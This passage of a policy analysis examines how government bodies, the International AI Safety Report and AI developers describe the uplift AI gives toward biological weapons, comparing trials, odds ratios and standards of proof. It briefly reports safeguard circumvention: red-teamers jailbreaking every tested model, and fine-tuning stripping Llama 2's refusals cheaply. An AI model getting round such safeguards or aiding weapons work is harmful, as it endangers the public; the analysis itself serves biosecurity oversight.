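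The next claim seems to go further than its source supports. Bengio and colleagues write that some models can generate designs for "novel pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents". They cite a paper in the journal *Immunity*, whose title refers to "computationally designed proteins" that mimic the way viruses evade antibodies. A protein that escapes antibodies is only part of a virus, and whether a virus carrying it would do more harm also depends on how well the virus spreads and how ill it makes people. Four months earlier, in the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues had cited the same paper for a narrower claim, that AI can help make viruses resistant to existing treatments.

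### The barriers that remain

None of these results establishes how much a would-be attacker still lacks. The 2026 edition addresses this in three places, with a different emphasis in each. In the main text, "some experts argue" that novices still face significant challenges in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. The Key Information box mentions "material barriers to weapons production" as one reason for the uncertainty about risk. The executive summary says only that it remains difficult to assess how much such barriers still constrain people.

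The main text is the most reassuring and the executive summary the least. The summary also mentions only "material" barriers, so a policymaker who reads nothing else would miss the skill needed to carry out a complex procedure, which is the obstacle that most research on uplift is about. The UK government was more definite in 2023, when it wrote that physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an impediment to sophisticated attacks up to 2025. No measurement published since then shows the obstacle shrinking, and "difficult to assess" is a fair description of the public evidence.

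The section cites three sources for the view that barriers remain: the review by Peppin and colleagues, and a book and an article from 2014 on expertise and tacit knowledge in weapons development. The 2014 works are relevant because they explain why people with good information have still failed. But they appeared eight years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether a chatbot that helps with a failed experiment weakens the obstacles they describe. The section also describes an "ongoing debate" about whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or enables novices, but the only source it cites for that debate dates from 2020, also before ChatGPT.

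### What changed since January 2025

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models against experts | Plans better than experts' 72% of the time | o3 above 94% of virologists at finding errors |
| Speed for novices | Faster than the internet alone, citing a study without a control group | Faster than internet searches alone, citing Anthropic |
| Uplift trials | No significant improvement over the internet | "Mixed": one with substantial help, older ones with little or none |
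| Company decisions | OpenAI raised its rating from low to medium | Three companies added safeguards |
| Biological AI tools | Better prediction of how proteins bind; gaps in DNA screening | Ratings of misuse potential, survey of safeguards, AI-designed virus |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Lower risk, mainly because materials are hard to get | Not assessed in the section |
| Secret evidence | Discussed in the Key Information box | Moved to a separate box on the difficulty of assessing risk |

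Bengio and colleagues kept the caveat that nobody knows how far test results translate into real attacks, but moved it closer to the claims it qualifies. They removed the comparison with "experts with a PhD" and the statement that AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices". They added a long passage on countermeasures, including screening DNA orders, better surveillance for new diseases, and measures that would help against any epidemic, such as cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. They also added material on the co-scientists, which they say can rediscover unpublished findings, citing papers by Google and OpenAI.

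The main claim also shifted from the technology to what companies knew about it. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that there was growing evidence of AI lowering barriers for novices and experts, a claim that later studies could confirm or refute. The sentence the 2026 edition repeats most often is about what three companies could not rule out. Later studies cannot refute it, because it records what the companies did not know in 2025.

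## How have UK and US public bodies described the same evidence?

Some public bodies ran tests or commissioned advice of their own, so governments did not have to infer the danger only from what AI companies could not rule out. These bodies reached very different conclusions. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote in the chapter *Public Safety* of a longer report that no current model offered help beyond what the internet already provided for work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Less than a year and a half later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that some of the barriers confining risky research to trained specialists "are eroding".

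The models improved a great deal between those dates, which explains part of the change. The rest comes from differences in what each body assessed, what it compared the models with, and what its readers had to decide.

### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute published its Trends Report in December 2025, just after the cut-off for evidence in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The Trends Report summarises two years of research on more than 30 AI systems, and four of its results concern help with laboratory work.

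| Test | Comparator | Result | Sample | Caveat from the institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written troubleshooting questions in biology | Experts, who scored 44% | Best models scored almost 90% higher | Number of questions not given | Automated grading still needs validation |
| Troubleshooting questions with photographs | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Models ahead of experts since mid-2025 | Three tasks, 20 attempts each per model | Results in controlled tests may not carry over to real use |
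| Non-experts writing laboratory protocols | Non-experts with the internet only | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Not given | Details of high-risk tests withheld |
| Novices doing laboratory work | None stated | Novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" | Not given | Further results to follow |

The 90% in the first row is relative to the experts' score of 44%. The best models scored a little over 80%, a lead of nearly 40 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute's executive summary describes the models as "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. But the models were tested on written questions, with other language models grading the answers, and not on helping anyone do an experiment.

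The human scores may also be a weak baseline. The institute recruited people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", and its example of an equivalent is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about pathogens but have little recent practice troubleshooting experiments. The institute doesn't give the proportion of policy specialists, so their effect on the 44% could be negligible or large.

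The photograph test comes closer to a beginner's situation. The UK AI Security Institute built the questions from problems a novice would meet when following a protocol, such as contamination or an unfamiliar instrument reading, and worded them as a novice might. This answers one objection to the Virology Capabilities Test, that a competent person had already described the problem. But someone still chose which photograph to show the model, and a real beginner might photograph the wrong thing or not notice that anything had gone wrong.

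AI agents did less well in one test of practical design work. They could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases, but they struggled to complete the design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The institute nevertheless wrote that AI help might cut this work from weeks to days. It reported success rates for finding sequences, but no measurement of the time saved.

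The institute doesn't name the models behind its scores, and it warns that the results show what models could do when tested and aren't a forecast. It also thinks it may be underestimating the models, because it often lacks the access needed to retrain them for a task and doesn't always give them as much computing power as they could use.

### What does 4.7 times the odds mean?

Participants who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, the process of producing a virus from its genetic material, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This result is evidence of uplift, because both groups were non-experts and the comparison group had internet access.

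Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds rarely means 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, the AI group's rate would be 34%, about 3.4 times as high. If half of the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, or 1.6 times as high. The UK AI Security Institute gives neither group's success rate, so readers cannot tell which example is closer to the actual result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if hardly anyone succeeded with the internet alone.

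The sample size is missing, but the width of the interval gives a rough minimum. If the interval is the usual 95% one from a simple comparison of two groups, the institute would have needed at least about 260 protocols to obtain it. One person may have written several, but the trial was still probably larger than RAND's exercise with 12 teams or OpenAI's trial with 100 people. The interval's lower limit of 2.8 is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

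This result shows a clear difference on written work, which the two trials of January 2024 did not find. It also fits the o1 models' win rates against experts later that year. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but a reader can no longer cite the null results of 2024 to describe how much newer models help people with written work.

The UK AI Security Institute uses "feasible" in a limited sense. It scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. To check the scale, it had "select protocols" tried in a laboratory, but it does not state how many or how it chose them. In its executive summary, the institute omits the word "select" and writes that AI-generated protocols "have since been proven feasible". Transformer went further and wrote that the institute had tested the non-experts' protocol writing in a real laboratory.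 The institute reports that models wrote some protocols that worked in a laboratory, and that non-experts with AI wrote better protocols than non-experts without it. It does not report that anyone carried out a non-expert's protocol.

### Novices in the laboratory

The claim about novices' laboratory work matters most to the dispute over tacit knowledge, and the institute gives the least support for it. It reports in two sentences that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in "internal studies", and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute doesn't identify the tasks or give a success rate. It also doesn't state whether the studies had a control group with internet access only, which is part of its glossary's definition of an uplift study.

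*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Ten novices tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with the internet and OpenAI's o1, others with the internet alone. The study was too small to give a statistically significant result. Its main lesson is that an experiment cannot detect uplift, even when it occurs, if most of the control group can complete the task. The British novices may therefore have succeeded because of the language model, or because a careful beginner with a search engine could have done the tasks.

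The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret. People who are determined to finish an experiment will probably ask more questions and make more attempts, so they could succeed more often even if the answers were useless. People who have already failed may stop asking. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of access.

The studies are separate from the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site ran that trial in Massachusetts, and its results were still pending when the 2026 edition was written. Hong and colleagues cite the Trends Report as other people's work, listing it among hands-on studies that had no more than ten participants, were short, or both, without specifying which applied. In their own trial,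 participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task for which they checked this.

The UK AI Security Institute has published its methods for the question tests and for scoring protocols, but it keeps the questions private. As of 26 October 2026, its blog had no write-up of the protocol trial or of the novices' laboratory work. Outsiders can therefore examine how the institute tests models, but they have only a few sentences in the Trends Report on its two findings about people.

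### Two American reports from the same order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led US government agencies to produce two reports on these risks in 2024. Readers could easily think the reports contradict each other.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent the first report to the White House in April and released it on 24 June. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's central finding, that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" because it could improve attackers' ability to plan and carry out attacks. The finding covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the report focuses on chemical and biological ones.

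DHS relied on the judgement of specialists. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), contributors came from DHS, the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and organisations that test models. The UK government had similarly relied on interviews in 2023. In early 2024, no one had yet measured how much a chatbot helps with laboratory work.

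DHS also described barriers and gaps that have little to do with chatbots. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), access to a laboratory remained a hurdle, but commercial "cloud labs" might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* notes that DHS considered AI together with limitations in US rules on biological and chemical security. A government could close such gaps without knowing how much uplift AI gives, and doing so would also reduce the risk from attackers who don't use AI.

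Some press coverage dropped the "may". On 29 April, when only excerpts were public, Barr (2024) wrote in ABC News's *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* that AI "will make it easier" to conceive and carry out such attacks. Mary Ellen Callahan, head of the DHS office responsible for the report, was also firm, saying in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors". But her statement is about barriers, not attacks, and, like the UK's "almost certainly" of 2023, it does not specify how far the barriers will fall.

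The second report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (30 July 2024), concerns the narrower question of whether the government should restrict companies' release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it.

NTIA made a stronger claim about biology than DHS did, and a stronger one than its evidence supported. It wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with open sources on the internet. The sentence's only footnote gives AlphaFold as a possible exception and cites no source for the claim itself. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had called it "unclear" how the information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models and search engines. It cited RAND's January 2024 exercise there, whose null result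 was too weak to rule out uplift.

RAND's exercise is also a poor match for NTIA's subject, open-weight models, because its teams used chatbots with the safeguards on. The danger of open weights is that users can remove a model's safeguards. NTIA cites a study in which researchers did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

### The marginal risk of opening a model

NTIA and the International AI Safety Report both use the term "marginal risk", but they measure it against different baselines. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains that NTIA assessed the risks specific to open weights, not the general risks of AI. NTIA's baseline therefore includes closed models.

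In the earlier example of students growing yeast, suppose a company's chatbot refuses to discuss yeast and nobody can get round the refusal, so 40% of its users succeed, the same as with a search engine. If the company then publishes the weights and others remove the refusals, 50% succeed, so opening the weights has added 10 percentage points. But if students could always get round the refusals, 50% would have succeeded with the closed chatbot too, and opening the weights would have added nothing. The open model's uplift over web search is 10 points in both cases, so a finding that openness adds little risk would not show that AI adds little risk.

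NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them for now. The advocacy group Public Knowledge summarised the reason as insufficient evidence to justify restrictions. The recommendation was not a finding that open models are safe. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" and that it therefore preferred to improve the evidence first. NTIA also acknowledged that it offered little insight into future models.

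Two later developments weaken NTIA's conclusion on biology. First, NTIA had said that better multi-step reasoning might create new risks, and OpenAI released its first o1 reasoning models less than two months later. Second, the safeguards on some closed models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for ways to make them answer forbidden biological questions. An expert took ten minutes to find one for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. As the safeguards on closed models become harder to get round, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds more risk than it did in 2024.

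The institute also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so keeping a model closed delays misuse more than it prevents it. Using outside data, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That estimate covers general ability and the length of tasks models can complete, and the gap in biology may differ.

### Independent advice and White House policy

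Biden's order also led to a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit institution that advises the US government. The Academies published the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025. The report is independent advice that no agency has to adopt.

The National Academies concentrated on biological AI tools, while most of the uplift trials concern chatbots. Their committee concluded that the tools of the time could help design simpler things, such as toxins and other molecules, but not a new virus from scratch. It gave a lack of suitable training data as one reason. It also noted that a computer design is harmless until somebody makes it, which still takes laboratory skill and equipment.

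The committee's statement about what the tools could not design was true in March 2025, but it became outdated six months later, when researchers published the AI-generated bacteriophage that the 2026 edition describes. The committee's point about laboratory work still stands.

The committee's conclusion is also compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's later result on protocols, because a person who wants to produce a known virus needs no new design and might get more help from a chatbot that explains each step than from a tool for designing proteins. The National Academies report covers a different subject, so it is not evidence that chatbots give novices no uplift.

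President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a policy statement. Its passage on biosecurity says that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens, and it cites no study of uplift. The plan proposes that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. It also assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones.

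Of the two proposals, screening DNA orders depends less on the evidence about AI. It would be useful even if AI added no risk, because it also hinders attackers who work from textbooks. CAISI's evaluations are a way to find out how much risk AI adds. The plan also supports open-weight models, so the administration kept NTIA's conclusion on openness even though it had abandoned the order that led to it.

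### Biological AI tools in 2026

Most of the UK AI Security Institute's blog posts in 2026 were about cyberattacks and the behaviour of AI agents. The assessment of a model called Kimi K3 that it published with CAISI in July covers only cyber capabilities. The institute returned to biology on 26 October with two studies, both about specialised tools rather than novices using chatbots.

In one study, the institute tested the filtering of dangerous training data as a safeguard for open-weight protein models and found it "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The filter removed the unwanted ability from the model without doing much damage to its other abilities, but someone who retrains the model may be able to restore what was removed.

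The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had raised this problem with NTIA in 2024. It pointed out that within a month of the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, others had retrained it on proteins from viruses that infect people. The centre concluded that a developer's decision not to give an open model a dangerous ability is "far from final". NTIA put this in a footnote. The institute's study gives the argument experimental support. It also suggests a limit on what policymakers can learn from Epoch AI's survey of safeguards, since a tool could be counted as having a safeguard even if a skilled user can undo it.

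The other study tests whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, keeping a tool private may protect it less than its developer intended when a scientific paper describes it. This also matters for how officials divide up the subject, as Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Specialists initially separated chatbots, which "raise the floor" for novices, from biological AI tools, which "raise the ceiling" for experts. A coding agent that can modify or build a biological tool connects the two, because a general-purpose model then helps its user obtain a specialised one. An assessment that covers only chatbots or only biological tools would miss that route.

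### Why the verdicts differ

| Body and date | Status | Main subject | Comparator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, April 2024 | Agency finding | AI and weapons of mass destruction, mainly chemical and biological | None in its main finding | Expert contributions |
| NTIA, July 2024 | Agency finding, with policy advice | Open-weight models | The internet and closed models | Published studies and public comments |
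| National Academies, March 2025 | Independent advice | Biological AI tools | None; what the tools could design | Scientific literature and expert judgement |
| White House, July 2025 | Policy | AI in general | None | No study cited |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Agency finding | Chatbots and AI agents | Experts, or people with the internet only | Its own tests |

Several of the apparent disagreements come from differences in subject and date. DHS's 2024 warning that AI may create new risks is compatible with NTIA's claim that then-current models added nothing to what was available on the internet, because DHS was describing possible future risks. NTIA's claim and the UK institute's result on protocols both use the internet as the baseline, so they would conflict if they described the same models, but the models are well over a year apart. Even so, NTIA's claim was too strong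 for the evidence available at the time.

The choice of comparison also affects how alarming a result sounds. The institute's most striking numbers come from comparing a model with experts, and only its result on protocols measures how much people gained from using a model.

Secrecy explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. A security department such as DHS can consult intelligence about what terrorist groups are attempting, while NTIA cites published studies and public comments. But DHS could have written "may create novel risks" with or without such intelligence, so readers can't infer from the phrase what the secret evidence contains. The UK institute's undisclosed evidence comes from its own research, which sometimes includes testing models before their release. It withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is a good reason to withhold a protocol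 but a weaker reason to leave out how many novices took part or whether there was a control group.

Each body also wrote for a different purpose. NTIA had to advise on whether to restrict a technology with many legitimate users, and it treated weak evidence as a reason not to restrict it. DHS's report came from an office whose job is to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and such an office has reason to warn of a severe danger even when the evidence is weak. The UK institute reported trends in what AI can do and did not estimate how likely an attack is.

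## Did the evidence change between editions, or the standard of proof?

Between October 2023 and February 2026, official verdicts on AI and biological weapons went from "still limited" to "could not exclude". The table compares four verdicts from the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, January 2025; Bengio and colleagues, February 2026).

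| Date | Verdict | Comparator | Type of user | Strongest evidence | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Impact "still limited" | Web search, but no study had made the comparison | Not specified | Interviews with experts; a classroom exercise without a control group | Studies "do not yet control for" web search |
| May 2024 | No "clear current threat" | The internet | "Malicious actors" of any skill | Two trials on paper, both with null results | No study of practical laboratory work |
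| January 2025 | "Growing evidence" of lower barriers | Experts with a doctorate; the internet | Novices and experts | OpenAI's tests of its o1 models | No published test of novices in a laboratory; secrecy |
| February 2026 | Developers "could not exclude" help to novices; evidence of uplift "mixed" | None for the developers' doubt; the internet for uplift | Novices | Anthropic's uplift study; a model that beat 94% of virologists on a test | Larger studies; how test results translate into risk |

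No two rows have both the same comparator and the same type of user, so the four verdicts don't describe the same risk, though each sounds more worrying than the last. The 2024 verdict concerns malicious actors in general and compares AI with the internet, while the best-known figure from January 2025 compares a model with experts. The 2026 sentence about developers has no comparator, so a system that "could assist novices" might help them more than a search engine does, or it might give them some help but no more than a search engine would.

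### Two standards of proof

The 2024 and 2026 verdicts also concern different questions. The Interim Report assessed whether there was clear evidence that AI gives uplift, while the developers' statements in the 2026 edition concern whether anyone could exclude uplift. When there is little evidence, the answer to both is usually "no". If nobody had ever run a study, for example, there would be no clear evidence of uplift and no grounds for excluding it.

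The same can happen after a study. A trial gives an estimate with a range of uncertainty around it. The result is clear evidence of uplift only if the whole range is above zero, and it rules out an uplift that matters only if the whole range is below the smallest uplift that would matter. In the yeast example, the range for the chatbot's effect was from about 9 percentage points worse to 29 points better. Suppose officials had decided that 20 points was the smallest gain that would worry them. The table shows how they would read that trial and three others with invented results.

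| Range for the chatbot's effect | Clear evidence of uplift? | Excludes a gain of 20 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −9 to +29 points | No | No |
| −4 to +6 points | No | Yes |
| +2 to +18 points | Yes | Yes |
| +12 to +40 points | Yes | No |

The choice of standard matters most in the top row, where the trial is too small to settle anything. Two officials can read the same results correctly and still give opposite impressions, one reassuring and one alarming. The first, who asks for clear evidence of a gain, will report that the trial found none, while the second, who asks whether a worrying gain can be excluded, will report that the trial could not exclude one.

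The two standards differ in who has to prove the case. Asking for clear evidence of uplift puts the burden on those who say an AI system provides it, just as a criminal court requires the prosecution to prove guilt. Asking whether anyone can exclude uplift puts the burden on those who say the system provides none, just as a medicines regulator requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe. Given equally weak evidence, the court acquits and the regulator refuses the licence.

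The standard of proof also affects what developers gain from testing. If officials wait for clear evidence of risk, a developer can avoid producing any by running only small trials or none. If officials instead require evidence that rules out the risk, the developer has a reason to run larger trials, because it can't clear its model without them.

Exclusion also has a weakness, because no trial can exclude every possible uplift. Whether a trial has excluded enough depends on how large an uplift would matter, and Bengio and colleagues give no figure.

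The International AI Safety Report first discussed the difficulty of ruling out risks from future models, and later from models already on sale. In May 2024, the Interim Report described future threats as "hard to assess and rule out". In January 2025, Bengio wrote that progress on tests made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". The First Key Update of October 2025 applied similar language to models already on sale when it described the doubts of Anthropic and OpenAI. By February 2026, this language was in the executive summary.

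In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still want clear evidence. They call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and ask for larger studies, but they moved that judgement to the body of the biology section and put the companies' doubts in the summary. The section lists what had changed since January 2025, but doesn't mention that its most prominent sentence is now about those doubts instead of the evidence of uplift.

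The UK government's 2023 verdict of "still limited" fits neither standard well. It implies that the government could rule out a large impact, although it had no controlled study. Officials later concluded that a large impact could not be ruled out, and the evidence supported that conclusion.

### One trial and two true sentences

On 18 February 2026, about two weeks after the second edition came out, Hong and colleagues published the largest wet-lab trial of novices so far. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, was one of its funders, so it is probably the study that Bengio and colleagues had described as unreported. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

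The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About half were studying biological subjects. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

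The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

So few people finished that the comparison can show hardly anything. If two more people in the language-model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, the true success rate with language models could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

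Hong and colleagues had planned for far more completions. They assumed success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with language models, or roughly 14 and 31 completions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

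A trial would have to be much larger to settle the matter. By a rough calculation, at these success rates it would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate. If language models made no difference, it would need more than 350 in each group to have the same chance of ruling out a doubling.

To get more information from their data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered. They estimated that language models raise a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the effect is positive at about 86%. (The upper limit is the same as in the main comparison, but only by coincidence.)

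For the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, although the raw count was slightly worse with language models. The estimate is higher because the statistical model also draws on the other results, and the language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The estimate of 1.32 suggests that the factor of 1.42 per task does not multiply over the three tasks, which would give nearly 3, probably because people who manage one task tend to manage the next.

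The clearest gain was in growing cells. About 69% of the language-model group (53 people) succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (42 people). That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions, and the language-model group also reached the goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the internet group had completed each of 21 steps. The models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further with them, but not finish more of them in eight weeks.

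A writer looking for clear evidence that language models help novices could summarise the trial by saying, "In the largest laboratory trial so far, language models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks." A writer asking whether a large effect can be ruled out could say, "The largest laboratory trial so far could not exclude the possibility that language models more than double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks." Both sentences are true, but many readers would think they described two trials that disagreed.

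Either sentence would be more useful if it stated how large an increase would be cause for concern. Someone who would worry only if language models tripled a novice's chance of success on a typical task can take some comfort from the trial, since the interval ends at 2.62. The trial does not settle the question for someone who would worry about a 50% increase. Hong and colleagues conclude that language models gave a modest benefit and did not "substantially increase" completion. That fairly describes what happened in their laboratory, but as a general claim about such models it depends on the later analysis, because the main comparison alone is compatible with a large increase.

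The models used make the trial especially relevant to the 2026 edition. With the companies' safety filters switched off, participants could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on 7 August, with only 11 of the 39 sessions left, so the trial provides little evidence about it. All these systems date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

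The trial also gives some idea of why high test scores did not lead to more finished work. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a novice would struggle to notice. The language-model group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, although help with photographs was one of the abilities experts had worried about since 2023. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

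### Better models or a different question?

One way to separate the two causes is to keep the question fixed and change only the evidence. The table does this for May 2024 and the end of 2025, using the studies from earlier sections.

| Question | May 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there clear evidence of uplift on written work? | No; two trials had null results | Yes, in the UK AI Security Institute's trial of protocols; Anthropic also reported substantial help |
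| Is there clear evidence of uplift in novices' laboratory work? | No; nobody had tested it | No; the published pilot had ten participants |
| Can anyone exclude a meaningful uplift for novices? | No | No |

The evidence on written work changed a great deal. The models improved, developers tested them without safeguards, and the newer trials found differences too large to attribute to chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which appeared in February 2026, too late for the second edition, had a similar result. Novices solving biology problems on a computer were right about 5% of the time with the internet alone and more than 17% of the time with language models.

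The researchers describe the group with language models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The group's accuracy was about three and a half times as high as that of the group without them. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so even the lower limit is well above 1. The exception to this improvement was a test of long written answers in virology, where the two groups scored about the same (0.53 with language models and 0.58 without).

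The evidence on laboratory work had hardly changed by the time Bengio and colleagues finished writing the 2026 edition. It could not exclude a meaningful uplift in either year. In May 2024 it couldn't do so because the only two trials were small and done on paper, and they hadn't tested practical work at all. The sentence that readers are most likely to remember from the 2026 edition would therefore also have been true of the evidence two years earlier.

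A good objection to this is that the companies' doubts in 2025 do reflect something about the models. In September 2024, OpenAI claimed to rule out the danger of its o1 models helping novices, relying on multiple-choice tests instead of a trial. That argument was already weak, and it became untenable for models that beat most virologists at troubleshooting. The doubts are therefore evidence that the easiest argument for safety had stopped working, which is different from evidence that novices could now succeed.

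The companies' own rules also mattered, because the safeguards of 2025 were precautionary. A precautionary rule requires a company to act before it has proof, so a report that describes the company's action will also repeat the rule's standard of proof. Bengio and colleagues may never have decided to shift the burden of proof in their executive summary. They were reporting an important new fact that the companies had already described in precautionary terms.

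The wording changed for different reasons in different parts of the subject. Statements about information, planning and troubleshooting became stronger mainly because models improved and researchers tested them better. For novices who would have to make a weapon, the wording moved from "no clear evidence" to "could not exclude" mostly because the question changed. Readers who place the two phrases on one scale will overestimate how much anyone learned about novices between 2024 and 2026.

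### Developers' findings since the 2026 edition

Anthropic had already reported measured uplift in 2025. Claude Opus 4 helped people with stand-in tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave specialists with doctorates a 1.97-fold uplift on a virus-reconstruction task, compared with the internet alone. Anthropic's main findings of 2026 also concern people with expertise or resources. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with the internet alone scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully viable. OpenAI's January 2024 trial had found no significant gain for experts.

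In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Here the company stated directly that a model could help attackers, whereas in 2025 it said it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. The 2026 statement is limited to a version without the protections that ordinary users encounter, and to groups that may already have a laboratory and trained staff.

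Anthropic uses two thresholds for such risks, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its system cards of June and September 2026, the company treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Treating a threshold as reached means deciding to apply safeguards. A company may do so because its tests showed the capability or, as with Claude Opus 4, because they could not rule it out. The decision is therefore weaker evidence than the sentence about well-resourced actors.

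In 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3 Codex model scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, against an expert baseline of 54%. When 19 scientists took the version without answer options in 2024, their median score was 42%. If OpenAI used the same version, a model from early 2026 was about as good as a typical scientist at working out what had gone wrong, but still short of OpenAI's higher baseline. This result suggests much less capability than the Virology Capabilities Test does, although both tests concern troubleshooting.

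"Could not exclude," the developers' earlier wording, is now too weak a description of the evidence on whether AI helps experts. Anthropic has since measured a gain in experts' written work and says its strongest model could help well-resourced groups. Both findings come from the company that sells the models, and neither shows that anyone has built a weapon.

The phrase would be too strong a summary of Anthropic's position on novel weapons, because the company has judged that its models have not crossed that threshold. Outsiders can question that conclusion, but it is not an admission of doubt.

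The phrase still fits novices, the group Bengio and colleagues applied it to. Based on the trial by Hong and colleagues, an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for a typical laboratory task with the models of mid-2025, but smaller increases remain possible. Nobody has published a comparable trial with models released in 2026, so this upper limit applies only to systems that the companies have since replaced.

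## Do the reports overstate the risk or understate it?

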